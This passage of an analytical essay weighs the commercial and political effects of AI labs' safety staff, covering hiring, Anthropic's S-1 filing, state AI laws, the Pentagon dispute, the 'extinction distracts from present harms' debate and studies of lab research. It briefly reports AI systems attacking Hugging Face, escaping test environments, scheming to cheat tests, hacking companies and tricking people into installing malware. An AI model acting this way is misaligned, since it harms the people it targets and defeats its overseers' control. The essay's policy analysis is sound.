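Zeki, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, has more recent data. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if it is no better at keeping people. Zeki put annual growth in these roles at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Since growth equals hires minus departures, these figures imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of these staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. Both results are rough,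 because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. Even so, faster growth does not fully explain Anthropic's ratio, which would have been only about 8 if it had lost people at OpenAI's rate, so something else is also keeping people there.

Anthropic's reputation for safety may attract employees, and in at least one case it did. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Jacob Coxon joined the company in 2026 because of that reputation. He soon became a very public critic. TechRepublic notes that Amodei would not match the enormous salaries Meta was offering, which suggests that many employees wanted something other than the highest pay.

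They may have wanted shares, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) listed Anthropic among three American companies that might go public that year at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Nolan spoke to five current and former DeepMind employees about why their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some also disliked DeepMind's turn from open-ended science towards products. DeepMind's safety team did not prevent these departures. The company hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

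Meta's record is evidence against the view that a lab needs safety researchers in order to recruit. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), Meta gained two engineers for each one it lost, the best result among the large technology companies. In the year to August 2026, it also hired 21% of the people who left DeepMind, not far behind Anthropic's 25%. Money can evidently do much of what a reputation for safety does to attract staff. Anthropic's reputation may still have let it hire people for less than Meta would have had to pay them. I find this narrower claim plausible, but on these figures only for Anthropic.

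### Investors

Anthropic's concern for safety clearly helped it raise its first money, because several of its early backers were worried about AI themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total the company has raised at $141 billion, so the $704 million from 2021 is only about half of one percent. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, since without it there might have been no company for later investors to buy into. Axios credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to an early focus on business customers, which is a more ordinary reason to invest than safety.

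Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, appeared in October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company adds that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its research, including its safety staff's research, and the company says a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also expects that it may become worse at measuring how aligned its models are.

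A company might disclose AI's risks in its prospectus to impress investors with its sense of responsibility, or to avoid lawsuits, since investors can sue over dangers it knew about and left out. The State of AI argues that talking about risk had long been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from competitors, but that in a prospectus it becomes a legal statement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

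A good deal of the length of Anthropic's risk warnings probably comes from cautious lawyers. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing with 15,600 in Meta's, but the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem, and plays down how much the company would give up for safety. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction sells shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* makes the same point as a joke, calling the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". A lab employee said in a forum discussion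 that executives tend to talk about extinction while their company is small and stop as commercial pressure grows, which is the opposite of what one would expect if such talk were a sales pitch.

Investors may still pay for milder reassurance, such as a sense that sensible people are in charge. Anthropic has promoted its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep the company to its public mission, partly by announcing distinguished trustees. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic may be right to call the trust independent, but someone who read only the announcements would probably still overestimate its power.

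### Lawmakers

De and colleagues found that all three companies they studied welcomed some regulation and wanted to shape it. Anthropic asked for rules that were "as surgical as possible", arguing that burdensome ones would discredit the cause of preventing catastrophes. Google preferred self-regulation for the vast majority of problems and advised governments to be cautious about making AI companies liable for harm. But it also wrote that leaving the most contentious uses to companies would be undemocratic, which suggests that keeping governments out was not its only aim.

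OpenAI's conduct over California's SB 53 fits the critics' account better, because the company publicised a serious danger from AI while arguing against a state's power to make its own rules about such dangers. The bill required frontier labs to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The next month OpenAI published research with Apollo Research, which tests AI models, on models that secretly pursue aims of their own.

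OpenAI's letter asked California to accept promises made elsewhere in place of the state's own requirements. Such a request is more persuasive from a company with respected researchers to carry out the promises, even if those researchers don't know about the letter. This request failed, and Newsom signed the bill, which took effect in January 2026. Anthropic, which also employs safety researchers, had endorsed the bill, so their presence does not commit a lab to either side.

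The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026, includes safety staffing among its terms. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If lawmakers accept these steps instead of binding rules, the companies will in effect have exchanged safety teams for lighter regulation. The outside auditors could make that exchange less one-sided.

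The accord also suggests that labs don't need a history of worrying about catastrophe to get favourable treatment. Meta and Nvidia received the same terms as Anthropic, and a company could apparently qualify by promising to set up a team.

Defenders of the safety staff object more broadly that a company that wanted governments to leave it alone would hardly tell them its product might kill everyone. Such warnings give lawmakers a reason to license the labs, inspect them or shut them down. Critics can answer that a large lab may welcome some regulation, because smaller competitors find it harder to comply. That would explain why a large lab might accept paperwork and testing requirements, but not why it would risk a ban or a long pause, which would hurt the largest labs most.

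### How AI developers borrowed the language of safety engineering

A lab can also gain trust by using terms that people already trust from other industries. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of doing this with the vocabulary of engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons. Their argument starts with how those engineers decide that something is safe enough.

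Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed much of the method during the Cold War. He distinguished a society's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm. Elected representatives, regulators and the public then decide how much of that risk to accept. Starr thought that a society that let its technical experts make that decision was behaving like an autocracy.

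The choice involves values as well as numbers. One can consider an individual's yearly chance of dying, or the chance of a single accident that kills many people. Starr suggested that, under the first approach, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life, and a design target of one per 100 million.

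Engineers turn a threshold like this into a requirement for a particular device. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once every 10 years without protection, and regulators will tolerate one such accident in 50,000 years. The emergency shutdown system has to reduce the risk by this factor:

(1 ÷ 10) ÷ (1 ÷ 50,000) = 5,000

The shutdown system must therefore fail no more than once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it, or 0.02% of the time. Engineers classify such requirements by "safety integrity level". Level 1 allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, and Level 4 allows only 0.001% to 0.01%. The shutdown system would have to meet Level 3, which allows 0.01% to 0.1%.

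The builders then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its threshold for a specific use in a specific setting. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. They have no general test that would certify a vehicle for land, sea and air.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed what they mean. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes setting a target on the basis of a safety case, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has already set. Anthropic's early scaling policy called for an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but it did not specify an acceptable probability or define "catastrophe". In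 computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI developers use it to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful.

Labs also test what a model can do in general, whereas an engineer would ask how a system might fail in one specific job. Khlaaf and West think this is especially dangerous in war. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. An official who sees a familiar term such as "safety case" may assume that a military AI system has passed the checks that term usually implies. Khlaaf and West also say that developers justify their looser standards by citing existential risk and an arms race with China, which leaves the companies deciding how many deaths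 are acceptable.

The criticism of the borrowed terms is easy to check and largely right. The public never chose the thresholds in the labs' frameworks, and most of those thresholds include no number that a regulator could compare with the risk from a power station. It is harder to establish whether the terms have misled a buyer, because that would require records of military purchases.

The proposed remedy suits some dangers better than others. An army can measure how often a system misidentifies targets, and can refuse to use it above a set error rate. Nobody has comparable failure data for a model that deceives its developers, and a terrorist, unlike a worn valve, adapts to safeguards, so a lab that wrote "0.02%" in its framework might be inventing the figure. Khlaaf and West treat autonomous misbehaviour as speculation, a position that is harder to defend since OpenAI's models attacked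 Hugging Face. General tests of what models can do are one of the few ways to anticipate such an event. They do not determine how much of the risk to accept, and on that question Starr's division of labour still seems sound.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This refusal differs from Khlaaf and West's portrayal of AI developers as eager to lower the bar for military use. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the defence department, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

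Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than announcements are, because the company lost a very large customer over it. But it is weak evidence about the catastrophic-risk staff. Anthropic's leaders could have taken the same position without them, and ethics scholars worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons at least as much as people who fear extinction do. A company that is firm on one issue also may not be firm on others. Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in the same year.

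Starr would probably have disliked both sides' approaches. A private company was deciding what the armed forces could do with a powerful technology, and the government's alternative was to permit anything the law did not yet forbid. Khlaaf and West would say that in a democracy, public deliberation should set the limits.

Anthropic's caution did not win it favourable treatment from this government. The company told prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court, because customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

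## Does talk of extinction draw public and political attention from present harms?

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, are among the harms that ethics scholars think get too little attention. Many of these scholars argue that talk of extinction is partly to blame because it draws attention away from harms AI causes now. To support this distraction argument, they have to show that talk of extinction contributes to the neglect, not just that people discuss extinction a great deal and present harms too little.

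### How critics make the argument

In May 2023 the chief executives of the leading labs and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the editors as comparing such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

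Ryan Calo, a law professor, believed most of the signatories were sincere, but he explained in Undark that year why companies might still like to talk about extinction. Warning about a hypothetical threat requires a few white papers, workshops and donations from a company, while reducing bias, surveillance or job losses requires far more. Calo agreed that people could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but said that in practice money and attention are finite, and that the signatories had themselves asked for "priority".

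*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette makers met in New York and decided to ask for more evidence on smoking rather than directly fight the evidence against it. "More research is needed" became a standard way for industries to put off regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead point to a future danger so large that current ones look small, and portray themselves as the only people who can control it. The article describes this strategy as new, since even the nuclear industry always played its risks down.

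Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed. At the time, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised America's voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

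The sequence also fits other explanations. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter, which gave officials another reason to consider more powerful systems. Historians know about the tobacco companies' plans from internal files that came out in lawsuits, and Kayser-Bril cites nothing similar from an AI lab. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was working than that they agreed on it in secret. His best evidence of intent is that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that exists only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. This doesn't show what safety researchers at other companies intend.

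In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, repeatedly criticized the industry's doomsday warnings and calls for regulation. According to summaries on its website, co-director Amba Kak argued that the warnings let companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. Her fellow director Sarah Myers West said that executives were cutting investment in basic security while issuing them. Their colleague Boyan Milanov described the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards. In an interview reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Timnit Gebru likewise accused the companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture" and said they should be liable under existing laws.

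Much of this debate is about power rather than attention. A legislator could spend a whole year on discrimination and still let AI companies write the law.

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, objects that the extinction claims are unscientific because nobody can prove or disprove them. Price's answer to Nature's editors also applies to her objection. Risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert estimates, and the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before they can safely ignore it. Price puts the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation at about one in 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. This argument is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, but it doesn't determine how much time or money to spend on it. Price accepts that resources are limited and wants one community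 to study near and distant risks together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that solving AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones.

### A formal version

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews so that readers could check each step:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
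   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their bills on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

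One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The institute therefore has an interest in people rejecting the argument, much as AI Now has an interest in people accepting it.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the increase better than talk of extinction does. In their view, the product attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. They add that some of the investment could pay for work on present harms.

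Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in AI policy, though academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. Tobacco and energy executives long dominated debates about their own products by playing down the risks, so wealth and power are enough to explain the prominence of AI executives. Lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute that lobbying to ordinary commercial interest. They argue that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating now.

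They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that year that their contracts kept them from warning regulators about risks, which suggests the company wanted less talk of danger of any kind. These examples are rather weak. A company apologising for an embarrassing product cannot choose the subject, so the apology reveals little about what its executives would prefer to discuss.

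Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. This part of their reply is now out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, later that year.

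The second premise connects the four effects to the conclusion, but Swoboda and colleagues deny that this connection is automatic. They argue that attention is not always fixed, and that thinking about a very large risk may lead people to consider the smaller ones that could contribute to it. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current harms might prioritize removing bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

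They conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the argument. Their reply about investment is persuasive, but their version of the argument includes more claims than a critic needs. Its second premise refers to all four effects together, so disproving any one of them blocks the conclusion. A critic could rely on just one effect. For example, if debates about superintelligence used up the hours a legislature had for AI, they would distract from present harms even if they attracted no investment.

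### What extinction headlines did to 10,800 readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a service that recruits survey participants, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender:

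- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Nobody took part in more than one study. In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate dangers, another read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

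Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. They realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in Study 3.

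The headlines worked in the obvious way. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The same headlines had mixed effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
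| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by luck.

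Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction argument, and it just misses that threshold. It is still worth taking seriously because it is larger than any increase in the table. But Study 3 repeated the question with more people, each of whom rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, and the fall disappeared. Study 3's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A plain average of the two studies gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

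In Study 3, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read the headlines and answered the survey in one sitting. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

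### Why readers' concern does not settle it

A survey respondent can rate their concern about both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but an editor can lead the front page with only one of them, and a foundation can't give the same money to two groups. If a legislative committee has time for ten hearings on AI and moves three of them from hiring software to superintelligence, it gives hiring software less attention, even if voters are as worried about it as before.

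Conversely, voters might lose interest in hiring software while officials who have already drafted a law on it keep working on it. Institutions respond to lobbyists, deadlines and scandals as well as to public opinion, so a survey result alone cannot show what they will do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise interpret the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open the effects on public agendas, funding and regulation.

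### The press and internet searches

Swoboda and colleagues cite 2023 trend data showing that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms grew or stayed level while talk of extinction rose. Funders also continued to support AI ethics organisations. This is evidence that interest in these harms did not collapse. But ChatGPT had just made millions of people curious about AI, and interest in its harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Funding for AI ethics could also have stayed steady while falling as a share of a growing total.

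Talk of extinction later faded, which allows a rough comparison. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described how people had stopped discussing the end of the world and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If talk of extinction had been drawing attention from present harms, those harms should have received more attention once it faded, and by late summer they apparently had. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. But companies were also building more data centres and more pupils were using chatbots, so opposition could have grown even if talk of extinction had not faded.

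Lennard finds it suspicious that executives renewed their warnings just as this opposition was spreading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the warnings followed the Hugging Face break-in and the escape of models from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, which could also explain the timing. Both explanations could be partly true, since an executive might be frightened by these events and also welcome a change of subject.

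Critics of the labs found outlets in the press in September, when the distraction argument would predict fewer reports on present harms. No count of articles settles whether there were fewer. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) described the damage AI was doing in fields such as war and health care. AI Now's website lists at least 18 press appearances between 14 and 30 September, in outlets including Nature, CNN and the Washington Post. Nine of the headlines are about doomsday or extinction. The extinction story therefore gave these critics a large audience, but they were often asked about extinction when they might have preferred to discuss present harms such as wrongful arrests.

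### Laws on catastrophe and laws on present harms

Lawmakers in several American states have turned to catastrophic risk. California has SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois had passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

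These laws show that the labs' warnings did not simply lead to self-regulation. They are less informative about distraction, because a new law on catastrophe doesn't show whether it displaced another bill. California passed its deepfake laws a year before SB 53, so legislators there acted on a present harm without first dealing with extinction. To show displacement, a critic would need to find a bill on discrimination or surveillance that had support until its sponsors or committee turned to catastrophe instead.

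The laws are also hard to attribute to talk of extinction. In September 2026, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, cited AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Lawmakers can worry about actual incidents like these without believing that AI might cause extinction. But the sponsors made this statement after their bills had become law, to explain why labs should slow down, so it is poor evidence of why the bills passed.

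Europe's record fits the distraction argument better. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover, among other things, AI used in hiring and policing, where ethics scholars have documented much of the present harm. Yet in August 2026, according to The Next Web, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. The rules for those models are partly aimed at catastrophic risks. A critic who had predicted that Europe would enforce rules on advanced models before rules against discrimination could claim to have been right.

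However, the postponement seems to have had a different cause. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package to reduce the burden of digital rules, citing unfinished technical standards. Talk of extinction had waned by then. A company that sells hiring software has reasons to lobby for a delay whether or not anyone fears superintelligence. Kayser-Bril could reply that the extinction story of 2023 had already made discrimination look minor to officials, but showing that would require evidence from the officials or their papers.

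The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced on 2 December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Legislators can evidently act quickly on a present harm with obvious victims and few respectable defenders. But they agreed on the ban before the September panic, so it doesn't show that they would have agreed to it during one.

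The US Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, who are critics of the industry, called the forums a stalling tactic that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They blamed this process rather than talk of extinction, and companies can use such forums to delay a law whether the topic is extinction or copyright.

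### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections took place about two months after Coxon's resignation, so they are a fair test of whether a wave of extinction news pushes present harms out of politics. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, AI was newly prominent. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, so present harms clearly remained a campaign issue after the extinction news.

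This is probably because voters pay electricity bills every month, and because opposition to data centres had organised before Coxon resigned. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had concluded a year earlier that campaigns centred on extinction do not produce sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. If that is right, talk of extinction draws little of voters' attention from present harms, although it could still influence a small number of officials and funders.

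Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) adds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and those funded by the industry did poorly, which would be surprising if fear of AI mainly served the companies. But the election gives scholars of bias and surveillance no reassurance, because neither subject is among the issues WilmerHale names. Those harms may get little attention, with or without talk of extinction, because they fall hardest on people with less political influence.

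### Lab staff and other sources of the warnings

Most of this evidence is about catastrophic-risk talk in general, which also comes from university scientists, campaigners, novelists and chief executives. Critics usually aim the distraction argument at the executives. Lennard writes about Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, and Kayser-Bril about the heads of AI companies. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may never give an interview, and could hardly divert a legislature's attention except by supplying material to people who do. (Whether the labs' own research has moved away from everyday harms is a separate question.)

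Coxon is the best example of a staff member who got the public's attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his resignation post had over 110 million views, and judged that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. The standing of lab researchers seems to have mattered, since the same fears would have been easier to ignore from a stranger.

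But similar warnings from staff had much less effect. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon's post spread much further, though he was only one person. So being an insider is not enough to attract wide attention. The break-ins, Hubinger's support and the post's wording may each have helped it spread, but they came too close together to separate their effects.

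The people who took Coxon's warning seriously wanted binding rules, while an official who rejected it preferred to rely on the companies. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar demanded hearings and a ban on superintelligence, and that JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen used the warnings to complain that America's protections were "completely voluntary". In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The Pentagon's Emil Michael dismissed the fears as a "doom loop" and said that free markets and cooperation with industry could limit the harm, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

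AI Now's Kak also saw an advantage, telling the Guardian that the news around AI safety had opened a "really important policy opportunity". A lawmaker who takes that opportunity might still write rules only for superintelligence and leave hiring software alone. A better test of the staff's influence would compare how many articles, hearings and bills dealt with present harms in the weeks before and after each of the episodes Fortune counted. A repeat of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could attribute the same warning to a lab researcher, a chief executive or a professor to test whether the speaker's job makes a difference to readers.

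## Has the labs' research turned away from everyday harms?

Researchers' time is limited, so if fear of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, the effect would probably show in the labs' own research. Critics who believe this has happened have to show both that labs study everyday harms less than they used to, or less than other researchers do, and that fear of catastrophe is the reason.

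### A count of 9,439 papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the generative AI research that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) published between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, which the team searched for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and only some from OpenAI, so the team also collected papers from both companies' websites.

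The search produced 9,439 papers. To find the ones on safety and reliability, the team kept those with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract and then had a language model check each one. The model classified 1,178 as relevant and put each into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias.

AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half the paper. By this count, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. The companies' papers had more citations, 119,845 against 78,858, so what the labs choose to study probably influences researchers elsewhere.

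The team ran a separate keyword search for eight subjects in which it considers AI products risky, including medicine, finance, misinformation and "behavioral" dangers such as flattery and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of them.

These percentages are shares of everything the institutions published on generative AI, not of their safety research. The keywords are also broad. A paper counts as medical if its abstract contains the word "hospital", even if it describes a useful tool for doctors. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were safety research, and the figure across all eight subjects works out at roughly 40%.

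The list also leaves out bias, surveillance and the treatment of data workers, which are among the harms that AI ethics scholars discuss most. Bias is instead one of the eight safety categories, and it is far more prominent in the universities' work than in the labs'. Strauss and colleagues exaggerate when they write that only academic researchers now pay attention to it. Labs still report some tests for bias when they release models, in documents that the count excludes.

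### How large is the gap?

The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, which is a ratio of 6.6 to 1. But the universities published more papers on everything, by 3,578 to 1,527, or 2.3 to 1. Dividing one ratio by the other allows for this:

(53 ÷ 8) ÷ (3,578 ÷ 1,527) ≈ 2.8

A university paper was therefore nearly three times as likely as a company paper to be about misinformation. The same calculation for the other subjects gives a less consistent picture:

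| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Behavioral dangers | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
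| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The gap is almost entirely in research on misinformation, medicine and finance. The two groups are about level on behavioral dangers and disclosure, and the companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, a category that includes fabricated answers from models.

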